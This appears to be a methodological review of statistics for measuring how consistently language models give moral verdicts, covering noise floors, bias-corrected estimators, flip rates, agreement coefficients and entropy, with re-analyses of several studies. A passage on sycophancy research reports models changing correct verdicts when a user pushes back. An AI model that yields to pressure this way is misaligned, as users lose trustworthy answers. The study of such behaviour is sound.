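*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) describes a noise floor that matches the comparison. The researchers wanted to measure how much an influence added to the prompt changed a model's choices, so they ran the whole baseline twice, changing only the random draws, and compared the two runs. On triage dilemmas, choice rates differed by 1.1 percentage points between the baselines and shifted by 15.0 points under influence. The researchers also counted how often the most common choice changed between the two baselines, which is the right noise floor for flips between modal verdicts. They did not repeat the baselines for reasoning models because of the cost.

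The flip rate from resampling alone matters most in small tests. A model with a 5% rate would show at least one flip in ten pairs 40% of the time (own calculation), so the single flips in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* are hardly evidence that the wording mattered.

Even a well-matched noise floor can mislead when it is high. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 language models as judges of other models' output. They gave each judge every item four times, twice with each of two wordings of the instructions, and subtracted the agreement on the identical prompt from the agreement across wordings. They warn that a judge that often gives different answers to the identical prompt has little agreement left to lose when the wording changes, so noise can look like stability. One judge looked less sensitive to wording inside an agent harness (software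 that runs a model as an agent) than through a direct connection, because its agreement on the identical prompt had fallen more than its agreement across wordings.

The squared difference explains why. If a model answers yes 95% of the time under one wording, a rewording can produce an excess of up to 0.90. If it answers yes half the time, the excess is at most 0.25, even if the rewording makes it answer no every time (own calculation). Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from cases where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. That cut-off would exclude many of the moral dilemmas people most want to know about. It seems better to keep them and report the floor beside the excess, since a small excess over a floor of 48% does not mean the model is stable.

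### Estimating the excess from a few answers

The probabilities so far have been known exactly, but in practice a researcher must estimate them from perhaps ten answers per wording. The obvious estimate, the squared difference between the observed shares of yeses, is biased. Suppose model B gets wordings 1 and 2 ten times each and has a 0.6 chance of answering yes to each. The true difference is zero, but one batch may contain seven yeses and the other five, which gives a difference of 0.2 and a square of 0.04. Another time the difference might be −0.2, and its square is also 0.04. Errors in both directions become positive when squared, so they don't cancel.

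Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, work out the correction. They wanted an AI agent to give in to a harmless substitute threat exactly as often as to a real one, which meant comparing two rates of yes/no answers that they could only sample. Let $\bar X$ and $\bar Y$ be the shares of yes answers in the two samples. On average, the squared difference between these shares is too large by exactly the variance of $\bar X-\bar Y$. As the two samples are independent, that is the variance of $\bar X$ plus the variance of $\bar Y$. The researcher can estimate both from the same answers and subtract them. For yes/no verdicts with *n* answers per wording, their formula reduces to

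$$(\bar X-\bar Y)^2-\frac{\bar X(1-\bar X)}{n-1}-\frac{\bar Y(1-\bar Y)}{n-1}$$

The divisor is *n* − 1 because a sample tends to vary slightly less than the distribution it came from. With seven yeses out of ten in one sample and five out of ten in the other, the estimate is 0.04 − 0.023 − 0.028, or about −0.011.

An unbiased estimate of a squared difference has to be negative sometimes if the true value is zero, even though the squared difference itself can't be. Replacing the negative estimates with zero before averaging over many dilemmas brings the bias back. Oesterheld and colleagues chose the squared difference between the rates over the plain distance because they know of no comparable unbiased estimate for the latter.

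Counting pairs of answers that disagree gives the same number. Take the share of disagreeing pairs between the two wordings, then subtract the average of the shares within each wording, where no answer is paired with itself. For seven and five yeses this gives 0.500 − 0.511, which is again −0.011 (own calculation). The estimator is the excess flip rate with the noise floor correctly matched, and it needs only two answers per wording.

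The naive method, which omits the correction, overestimates the excess most for noisy models. With ten answers per wording, it would on average put model B's excess at 0.052, thirteen times the true 0.004, while model A's would rise only from 0.384 to 0.402 (own calculation).

Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested such a correction in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, using models that choose the better of two answers. As a control, they treated identical prompts as if they were different wordings, so the true effect of wording was zero. With two calls for each combination of prompt and answer order, one Qwen model scored 0.0406 before correction and −0.0053 after. On real rewordings, with four calls each, the uncorrected scores made Qwen3.6 look more sensitive to wording than Gemma-3, at 0.025 against 0.019. Correction reversed the order, to 0.005 against 0.018, because most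 of Qwen's disagreement came from variation between repeated calls. The reversal holds for the fifty items they used but is a little less certain for new items, where the margin of error for the difference just includes zero.

A model that gives everything nearly the same rating would also score close to zero. Oesterheld addresses this in a blog post on whether models rate a critique of a philosophical argument the same way after rewording. He draws 20 to 40 ratings per wording, applies the estimator, and divides by the variance of the model's ratings over the whole dataset. The score then compares how much a model's ratings vary between equivalent texts with how much they vary between texts of different quality. He acknowledges that a model could improve its score by giving more extreme ratings. A yes/no test of dilemmas could use the same division to avoid rewarding a model that always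 answers no.

An average flip rate based on only a few dilemmas stays imprecise even if each one is asked hundreds of times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variance due to the choice of questions from the variance due to sampling the answers. Collecting more answers to the same questions reduces only the sampling variance. Once a researcher has a handful of answers per wording, spending the remaining budget on new dilemmas usually improves precision more than spending it on more answers.

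### Eleven edits to 2,939 quarrels

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the largest experiment on flips in moral verdicts. They made eleven edited versions of each of 2,939 Reddit posts from January to March 2025. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all since superseded, judged every version, producing about 129,000 verdicts. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame, or that more information was needed.

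Three of the edits changed the surface of the story by deleting a minor sentence, altering a trivial detail or adding an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather. They flipped 7.5% of verdicts on average, with little difference between the three. The two changes of point of view flipped 24.3% on average. Third-person narration flipped 27.3% and the first-person rewrite flipped 21.3%. Six persuasion cues, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", flipped 10.8%.

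Not all of these numbers measure inconsistency, because a persuasion cue adds information, and a sensible adviser might give some weight to the opinion of people who know the narrator. Reporting that others blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 points. Adding a sentence in which narrators defended themselves raised that share by 1.9 points rather than lowering it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report a flip rate of 12.4% over all the edits, but that average depends on how many edits of each kind they wrote, including six persuasion cues and only two changes of viewpoint.

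The point-of-view figure is also hard to interpret because the published prompts give the original, first-person and third-person versions separate instructions and different answer labels. The original version uses the forum's own labels, such as "YTA", whereas the first-person version uses labels like "At_Fault". A flip between them could come from the story, the instructions or the labels. Changing the instructions alone flipped many verdicts in the paper's own protocol tests, so it would be wrong to attribute the full 24.3% to narrative perspective.

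The audit of a hundred edits is also less reassuring than its 94% pass rate suggests. One reviewer noted unintended changes in 19 edits and the other in 8, and their percentages imply that they flagged only one edit in common (own calculation). At least one reviewer therefore saw an unintended change in 26 of the 100. Most were presumably harmless, but the reviewers evidently didn't share a standard for what counted as an unintended change.

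### Are the surface flips just noise?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits behave like textual noise, because the 7.5% flip rate under those edits lies within a noise floor of 4–13%. But that range is the spread of floors across the four models. GPT-4.1's flip rate under surface edits was nearly twice its own floor, and Claude's was slightly above its own.

The floor is also too high. It is the share of dilemmas on which three runs of the unedited text were not unanimous, which is $3pq$ when there are two possible verdicts with probabilities $p$ and $q$. If a flip means a departure from the most common baseline verdict, resampling alone produces flips at a rate of $pq(1+4pq)$. This is one third of the published floor when the model is nearly certain and two thirds when it is evenly split. The table gives the corrected range for each model (own calculation).

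| Model | Published floor | Matched floor | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

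If the baseline is instead a single run, the matched floor is $2pq$, the top of each range, so the claim fails under either rule. With more than two possible verdicts, the floor can slightly exceed the range, but only where three runs give three different answers. This must be rare, because at least 86% of dilemmas get the same answer every time.

GPT-4.1 and Claude clearly exceed the matched floor. Qwen does too, unless its noise comes mostly from dilemmas on which it is evenly split. In that case its rate is still about a point above the floor, but the difference is within the margin of error. Only DeepSeek's surface flips could be entirely noise. Across the four models, surface edits seem to add about two to five percentage points to the flip rate that resampling alone would produce. The effect is small, and part of it may come from edits that accidentally changed the story, but the evidence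 does not support calling it zero.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also observe that the surface flips were about equally common in both directions. Pure noise would produce this balance, but so could an edit that reliably moved verdicts towards blame in some dilemmas and away from it in others. Running each edited version several times would distinguish the two, because only a real shift would persist across runs.

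### Do flips come from undecided cases?

Flips cluster in certain dilemmas. Across the twelve surface comparisons per dilemma (three edits, four models), 59% of dilemmas had no surface flip. If each comparison had flipped independently at 7.5%, about 39% would have had none (own calculation).

How flips cluster depends partly on the baseline verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report flip rates of 54.0% where the model had blamed no one, 50.6% where it had blamed everyone, 29.8% where it had blamed the narrator and 8.9% where it had blamed the other party. The order is believable, since a verdict that spreads the blame evenly is easy to change, but the sizes are doubtful. Even with more than half of baseline verdicts blaming the other party, the four rates would average at least 18% (own calculation), yet they report 12.4% for all edits. They also give a rate of 30.2% for "no one at fault" elsewhere.

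To see whether undecided cases flip more, they asked the models some of the original questions fifteen times. They used fourteen answers to compute normalised entropy, which measures how spread out the verdicts are, and the other as the baseline for counting flips. Entropy predicted flips in all four models, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. The predicted flip rate rose from 15–25% at an entropy of 0.05 to 35–55% at 0.4. They infer that the edits push ambiguous cases toward one verdict or another.

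Holding out one answer keeps the same random draw from entering both measures, but resampling alone still produces some flips, and their rate also rises with entropy. When entropy is normalized for five verdicts, a value of 0.4 corresponds to a split of about 65 to 35 between two of them. Resampling the unedited question would then change the verdict about 45% of the time, which is in the middle of the range attributed to the edits. At an entropy of 0.05, resampling would change the verdict only about 3% of the time, far below the observed 15–25% (own calculation, assuming two competing verdicts). These rough figures suggest that the edits may have added more flips where the models had seemed decided than where they had seemed uncertain.

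Evidence from other experiments is mixed. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) studied flips when a user pushes back against an answer, and subtracted a proper control, a replay of the same conversation without the user's line. The effects were several times larger near the boundary between two verdicts, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva would expect. But in the most affected cases, about half of the total effect came from items on which the model was certain, presumably because there are so many of them. Huang and Zhang also object to using a single flip rate because it counts a model correcting a mistake the same way as a model giving in to pressure.

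*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares flip rates with how often a model's baseline verdicts lie close to the boundary. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were decisive on the plain scenarios but often reversed their verdicts when a version added emotional details or stressed consequences. Those versions are not paraphrases, so a reversal may be reasonable. The reversals still show that steady verdicts under resampling poorly predict how a model will respond when the text changes.

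### Changing the task and keeping the story

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found their largest flip rates when they changed the instructions, in a test on 100 unedited posts. In the main experiment, the model gave its verdict first and then explained it. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system prompt (standing text that a model receives before the user's message) changed 22.5%. The verdicts under these two alternatives differed from each other in 28.0% of cases. All three rates are far higher than sampling noise alone could plausibly produce.

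GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models under resampling but the least consistent when the instructions moved to the system prompt, which flipped 39% of its verdicts, compared with 11% of Claude's. With 100 posts per model, each figure is uncertain by up to ten points, but the gap is too large to be chance. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the instructions as identical, but the published system prompt gives shorter definitions of the verdicts, so location was not the only change.

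The paper concludes that the choice of protocol matters more than any edit to the story. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the posts in the protocol sample were easier to flip. Verdicts blaming the other party were the most stable, and they made up 55.6% of baseline verdicts in the main experiment but only about 33% in the protocol sample (own calculation). A fair comparison would use the same posts for both kinds of change.

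The most dramatic result came when the models received the story with no instructions and simply gave advice. In this condition, 55% of the verdicts differed from the main experiment, and the share blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. This result needs the most caution because another language model classified the advice into verdicts. On 59 test replies, it matched one human rater 47.5% of the time and the other 55.9%, while the two humans matched each other 67.8% of the time. It also found no verdict in 40% of the replies, compared with 15–19% for the humans. Much of the 55% may therefore be misclassification. The classifier was much more reliable at the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator, so the finding that the models blame people less when nobody asks for a verdict is better supported than the flip rate.

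## Agreement coefficients and the correction for chance

A model could achieve a flip rate as low as 10% without reading the dilemmas. If it answered "permissible" at random 95% of the time, two of its answers would match in 90.5% of cases (own calculation). Agreement coefficients are meant to discount such chance matches. Researchers developed them to compare human raters and now also use them to compare a model's verdicts across wordings or repeated runs.

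### How the coefficients work

Most of the coefficients for categorical verdicts have the same form:

$$\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, the share of verdict pairs that match, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative score means less agreement than chance. The coefficients differ mainly in how they calculate $P_e$.

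*Cohen's kappa* compares two sets of verdicts, such as those from two wordings. Let $p_1(v)$ and $p_2(v)$ be the shares of dilemmas that receive verdict *v* under each wording. The expected agreement is then

$$P_e=\sum_v p_1(v)\,p_2(v)$$

This is how often the verdicts would match if each wording kept its overall shares but scattered its verdicts over the dilemmas at random.

*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to any number of wordings or runs. It averages the observed agreement over all pairs, pools the verdicts to get one share $\bar p(v)$ for each verdict $v$, and sets $P_e=\sum_v \bar p(v)^2$. Even with two wordings, pooling can make the result differ slightly from Cohen's kappa. Suppose 20 of 100 verdicts flip between wordings, and the other 80 divide evenly between yes and no. If the flips go equally in both directions, both kappas are 0.60. If all 20 go from yes to no, Cohen's kappa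 rises to 0.62 and Fleiss' stays at 0.60 (own calculation). Flips that all go the same way hardly justify a higher score, so Fleiss' kappa seems preferable for paraphrase tests.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between verdicts on the same dilemma, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between verdicts drawn from the whole pool. The researcher decides how much each kind of disagreement counts, which makes alpha usable for ordered scales. Alpha can also be computed when some answers are missing. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) uses it partly because models sometimes returned invalid codes. In moral tests, though, a missing answer is often a refusal. If a model refuses under one wording and answers under another, treating the refusal as missing hides an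 inconsistency, so it would be better to count refusal as a verdict.

*Gwet's AC1* pools the verdicts as Fleiss' kappa does, but with *K* possible verdicts it sets

$$P_e=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_v \bar p(v)\,\bigl(1-\bar p(v)\bigr)$$

For a yes/no verdict, this expected agreement is 50% when the verdicts are balanced and falls towards zero as one verdict's share approaches 100%. This assumes that raters agree by chance only when they guess, and that unbalanced verdicts suggest little guessing.

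For numerical ratings, researchers use the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which in its simplest form is

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variance of ratings between dilemmas. The denominator adds the variance within a dilemma, across its wordings or runs.

| Coefficient | Best suited to |
|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two wordings or runs with categorical verdicts |
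| Fleiss' kappa | Several wordings or runs, with the same number of verdicts for every dilemma |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Missing answers, ordered scales, any number of wordings |
| Gwet's AC1 | Categorical verdicts when one of them dominates, if the model is known to discriminate between dilemmas |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical ratings |

### When nearly every verdict is the same

Suppose a model judges 100 dilemmas, each in two wordings. It answers "permissible" to both wordings of 90 dilemmas, "impermissible" only under wording 1 for five, and "impermissible" only under wording 2 for the other five. Each wording therefore has 95 permissible verdicts and 5 impermissible ones, so the chance agreement used in Cohen's kappa is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. The observed agreement of 90% is slightly lower, so kappa is negative. The table compares this set with a balanced one (own calculation).

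| | Lopsided set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| "Permissible" both times | 90 | 45 |
| "Impermissible" both times | 0 | 45 |
| One of each | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement for kappa | 90.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Expected agreement for AC1 | 9.5% | 50% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The model changes its verdict on ten dilemmas in each set, yet kappa indicates worse-than-chance agreement in one set and very high reliability in the other. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem.

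High agreement with a low kappa also occurs in real data. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report in an appendix that the two reviewers who checked their edited dilemmas for faults agreed 98% of the time on one question, with a kappa of 0.00, and 94% of the time on another, with a kappa of −0.02. The formula gives a kappa of zero at 98% agreement if one reviewer objected to two edits in a hundred and the other to none (own calculation). In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), human annotators answered yes to one question in 11.8% of cases, and the same answers gave a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846. Kappa can also reverse a ranking based on percent agreement. In *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026), which used a language model to code scientific papers, one variable had 91.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.36, while another had 68.7% agreement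 and a kappa of 0.49.

Kappa is also unstable in lopsided sets, so neither a high nor a low value is reliable there. If one of the ten split dilemmas had been judged "impermissible" under both wordings, kappa would have been 0.13 instead of −0.05 (own calculation).

The negative score contains some information. The model gave ten "impermissible" verdicts in all, and each time it gave the opposite verdict under the other wording. These data give no evidence that its "impermissible" verdicts depend on what the dilemma describes. Neither the raw agreement of 90% nor the AC1 of 0.89 shows this.

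### Chance agreement with oneself

Raw agreement needs correcting for chance because raters can agree without sharing a standard. Two people who approve of nearly everything, for example, will often agree on cases they have barely read. Likewise, a model that tends to answer yes will often give the same answer to any two wordings of a question. The number of options also matters, since random answers match more often with two possible verdicts than with five.

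A sceptic can reply that one model answering twice differs from two raters, who might agree by luck because both are guessing. The model has a fixed verdict distribution for each prompt, and it may often answer "permissible" because the dilemmas describe harmless acts. Subtracting the matches this produces would then penalise the model for the researcher's choice of dilemmas. The correction also depends on the other 99 dilemmas, which don't matter to a person asking about a single quarrel. That person wants to know how likely the advice is to flip, and raw agreement on similar dilemmas measures this directly.

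Researchers do not agree on how to define chance agreement. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) had 19 configurations of language models rate people's moral responsibility in two healthcare stories, ten times for each version of a story, and measured how often each model gave its most common rating. The median across models ranged from 63% to 84%, depending on the question. The paper compared these figures with a chance level of 20% on five-point scales and 14% on seven-point scales. These baselines assume that a guessing model would use every point on the scale equally often. They are also too low for this measure, because ten random ratings are rarely spread evenly across the scale. With ten random choices among five options, the most common one would have an average share of about 38% (own calculation). The medians are still higher than this, but a model that answered 4 to every question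 would also score above chance.

Kappa's notion of chance has a definite meaning even for a single model. Suppose the model answers yes to dilemma *i* with probability $p_i$, and the researcher resamples every dilemma. With many dilemmas, Fleiss' kappa approaches (own calculation)

$$\kappa=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$. The numerator measures how much the chance of a yes differs between dilemmas, and the denominator is the total variance of the yes/no verdicts. Kappa is therefore the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from the choice of dilemma, which makes it a close relative of the intraclass correlation. "Chance" means comparing the model's answer to one dilemma with its answer to another picked at random.

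Shuffling the data produces chance agreement in this sense, without assuming that the raters were guessing. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) reports an average intraclass correlation of 0.441 for human ratings of emotional scenarios, and −0.009 after shuffling the ratings across scenarios.

This answers the complaint that chance is meaningless here, but the point about the single user still holds. A low kappa can mean that the model's verdicts are noisy or that the dilemmas all deserve much the same answer, and kappa alone doesn't show which.

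### A model that always gives one answer

A model that answers "no" to every dilemma is a good test case for any consistency metric. Its raw agreement is 100% and its flip rate is zero. AC1 is 1, because its expected agreement is zero. Both kappas and alpha are undefined (zero divided by zero), which reveals the problem if someone notices it. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two human annotators checked 202 paraphrased scenarios and gave all of them the same label on one criterion, so Cohen's kappa was undefined for that criterion. If a researcher averages kappa over many models and the software skips undefined values, the constant models are silently dropped.

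When behaviour is nearly constant, the coefficient is defined but misleadingly low. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters coded 449 days of conversation between language models and a simulated user. Alpha was negative for the four models that almost never changed their behaviour, although the raters agreed about them more than about any others.

A more realistic case is a model that answers "permissible" at random 95% of the time. Its expected raw agreement is 90.5%, its AC1 is 0.90 and its kappa is 0, so only kappa reflects the randomness. But a careful model that rightly considers every act in the set permissible, and slips 5% of the time, would get the same three numbers. Adding dilemmas that call for the other verdict separates the two models. If the researcher adds 100 plainly impermissible acts, the careful model answers "impermissible" on 95% of them, and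 its kappa rises to 0.81. The random model still answers "permissible" on 95% of them, and its kappa stays at 0 (own calculation).

Chance correction therefore works well only with a varied set of dilemmas. If the model's verdicts are split almost evenly across the set, kappa and AC1 nearly coincide. If most of the verdicts are the same, AC1 seems the wrong remedy unless other evidence already shows that the model distinguishes between dilemmas. AC1 is highest when a model gives every dilemma the same verdict, which is the failure that the correction should reveal.

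### Ordered scales and numerical ratings

On a scale from "clearly wrong" to "clearly right", moving one step is a smaller inconsistency than moving from one end to the other, but Fleiss' kappa treats both as complete disagreement. When three people rated a chatbot's answers from 0 to 2 for *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), Fleiss' kappa was therefore lower than the ordinal version of alpha, which gives partial credit for neighbouring scores. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa, also gives partial credit, but it compares only two sets of ratings at a time, so the researchers averaged it over pairs of raters.

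The choice of weights can change the coefficient a great deal. Quadratic weights penalize a disagreement by its squared distance, so on a five-point scale a one-point difference counts only a sixteenth as much as a four-point one. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), two AI judges scored features of model-written texts about moral dilemmas. On one feature, they gave exactly the same score only 55.7% of the time, but their quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.722. A kappa that high therefore doesn't mean that the judges mostly gave the same score.

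The intraclass correlation comes in several versions, and one difference that matters for consistency tests is whether a uniform shift in ratings counts as disagreement. If a second wording raises every rating by one point, the "consistency" version is still 1, because the dilemmas keep their order and spacing, but the "absolute agreement" version falls below 1. A paraphrase test needs the absolute agreement version because it should detect a wording that makes every act look worse.

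The other choice is between the reliability of a single answer and that of an average. If single answers have reliability *r*, the average of *k* answers has reliability

$$\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 100 people completed a personal values questionnaire with three parallel forms. For one group of values, a single form had an intraclass correlation of 0.66 and all three together had 0.85, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) reports coefficients above 0.999 for the mean of four runs when a language model classifies users' states of mind, but warns that the single-run figure is the realistic one wherever the system runs only once. The single-run figure is also the relevant one for people who ask a chatbot for advice once.

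Even for single ratings, the intraclass correlation can be much higher than kappa. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, models scored medical summaries five times each. The intraclass correlation was at least 0.88 in every configuration, while Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.32 to 1.00.

### Coefficients for models' moral verdicts

Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) give the clearest recent example on moral dilemmas in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*. They wrote 60 short medical cases, each ending in a yes/no question about a proposed action, and put each case to five models three times, with identical prompts and the temperature at zero. They report Fleiss' kappas between 0.80 and 1.00 for agreement across runs. The table adds values for individual models, calculated for this report from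 the paper's counts.

| Model | Yes answers | Same answer in all three runs | Agreement between pairs of runs | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 85% | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 90% | 93.3% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 95% | 96.7% | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 17% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

DeepSeek-R1 has the same 90% agreement and kappa of 0.80 as the balanced set in the worked example. Its kappa is that high because it answered yes almost half the time. With the same agreement but Llama's share of yes answers, its kappa would have been 0.64 (own calculation). Llama, a small model from 2024, got its perfect score by answering yes to the same ten cases every time. Although its verdicts never changed, it was the lone dissenter in 13 of the 19 cases where four models agreed and one did not.

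The models agreed on 79.0% of cases, with a kappa of 0.55. On the 20 cases about technology, raw agreement was also 79.0%, but kappa was 0.50. Raw agreement was higher on the hard cases than on the easy ones (80.0% versus 75.3%), while kappa was slightly lower (0.47 versus 0.49). With only 8 hard cases and 17 easy ones, neither ordering means much, but a researcher who reported only one measure could have presented its ordering as a finding.

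*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports agreement between repeated ratings. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored how far other models' answers departed from human values, three times each at temperature zero. The intraclass correlation was 0.977, and 94% of scores were identical in all three runs. The researchers used a version of the coefficient that usually ignores uniform shifts between runs, but any such shift must have been small because so many scores were identical.

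Coefficients are lower when the prompt changes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report a kappa of 0.55 between their structured protocols. Many researchers report no coefficient. Huang gave three models the same moral prompts again after days or weeks and found raw agreement of 97.5%, 98.8% and 85.6%. Readers cannot convert these figures into kappas without the shares of yes and no verdicts. The 85.6% could correspond to a kappa anywhere from about −0.08 to 0.71, even if the shares were the same both times (own calculation). Publishing the full table of paired verdicts would let readers compute whichever coefficient they trust.

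### Why "substantial agreement" does not travel

Researchers often translate coefficients into words. A common scale for kappa divides the range from 0 to 1 into five equal bands, called slight, fair, moderate, substantial and almost perfect. *Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking* applies this scale to repeated runs of a medical exam. Krippendorff's thresholds for alpha are stricter, at 0.80 for reliable data and 0.67 for tentative conclusions. For the intraclass correlation, *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) follows a convention that puts "moderate" at 0.50, "good" at 0.75 and "excellent" at 0.90.

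These labels depend on the set of dilemmas as much as on the model. If a model gives its preferred verdict on every dilemma 95% of the time, whichever verdict that is, its raw agreement under resampling is always 90.5%. The table shows results for such a model, with only the mix of dilemmas changing (own calculation).

| Dilemmas where the model prefers yes | Fleiss' kappa | Label | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
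| 50% | 0.81 | almost perfect | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.61 | substantial | 0.87 |
| 95% | 0.45 | moderate | 0.89 |
| 98% | 0.25 | fair | 0.89 |
| 100% | 0.00 | slight | 0.90 |

The model is equally noisy in every row, yet it collects all five labels.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows the same effect in KR-20, a coefficient that measures whether the items on a checklist rank answers consistently. When Zhu simulated an AI grader with a fixed error rate of 4.72% and varied only how much the graded answers differed in quality, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu therefore objects to a published rule of thumb that a model with reliability below 0.7 is unfit to judge, and asks researchers to report the spread of the test set alongside any coefficient. For moral dilemmas, the equivalent figure to report is the share of each verdict.

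Researchers describe similar coefficients in different words. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call kappas of 0.31 to 0.34 "poor" when they compare verdicts with free-form advice. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, had three people choose between two actions in each of 100 everyday dilemmas, and describe kappas of 0.32 to 0.36 as "moderate". On the common scale, both ranges are "fair". In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, two AI judges reached an alpha of 0.627, which is below Krippendorff's lower threshold. When the same answers were sorted into three categories, the weighted kappa was 0.651, which the researchers call substantial.

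It is better to compare a model's consistency with that of people on the same items. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) used tests of sexism, racism and morality with alternate forms of the items, and collected human responses as a baseline for the models' consistency. Using the same items for both removes most of the dependence on the test set, but some remains because people may divide their verdicts differently from the model.

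## Entropy and divergence of verdict distributions

Entropy measures how hard a model's next verdict is to predict. It can be calculated for a single dilemma, whereas an agreement coefficient is calculated over a whole set and depends on which dilemmas are in it. Entropy can also be split into a part due to resampling and a part due to wording.

### How spread out the verdicts are

The *Shannon entropy* of a verdict distribution $P$ is

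$$H(P)=-\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of verdict *v*, and verdicts with zero probability contribute nothing. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A model that always answers yes has an entropy of 0. One that answers yes half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a yes/no question. The curve is steep near certainty and flat in the middle: a 90–10 split already has 0.47 bits, an 80–20 split has 0.72 and a 60–40 split has 0.97. The same formula works for free-form answers once someone has sorted them into clusters of meaning.

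*Normalised entropy* divides $H(P)$ by $\log_2 K$, the maximum entropy for *K* possible verdicts, so it always runs from 0 to 1. Scores still aren't comparable between tests with different numbers of options. An even split between two verdicts scores 1 on a yes/no question, 0.43 with five possible verdicts and 0.36 on a seven-point scale (own calculation).

Published figures also differ in their units. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It asks each question five times, so its maximum of 1.609 nats can occur only if all five answers are different.

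Entropy treats verdicts as unordered labels. A model whose ratings are split evenly between 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale has the same entropy as one split evenly between 1 and 7, although the second is far more erratic. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) therefore also uses the Wasserstein distance to compare a model's moral ratings before and after a cue. This is the average number of scale points that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance is 1 if every rating moves from 4 to 5, and 6 if every rating moves from 1 to 7.

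### Splitting the total in two

Suppose a researcher has *m* wordings of one dilemma. Let $P_w$ be the verdict distribution under wording *w*, and $\bar P$ the average of these distributions, which is what one gets by pooling the verdicts with equal weight for each wording. To compare a single wording with the pool, one can use the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

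It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as *Q* becomes a worse guide to verdicts drawn from *P*. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* is the average divergence of the wordings from their pool:

$$\text{JSD}=\frac1m\sum_w D(P_w\,\|\,\bar P)$$

Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference gives

$$\text{JSD}=\frac1m\sum_w\sum_v p_w(v)\log_2 p_w(v)-\frac1m\sum_w\sum_v p_w(v)\log_2\bar p(v)$$

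The part before the minus sign is the average entropy within wordings, with its sign reversed. In the part after it, $\log_2\bar p(v)$ is the same for every wording, so averaging over wordings turns $p_w(v)$ into $\bar p(v)$, and what remains is the entropy of the pool, again with its sign reversed. Rearranging the terms gives

$$H(\bar P)=\frac1m\sum_w H(P_w)+\text{JSD}$$

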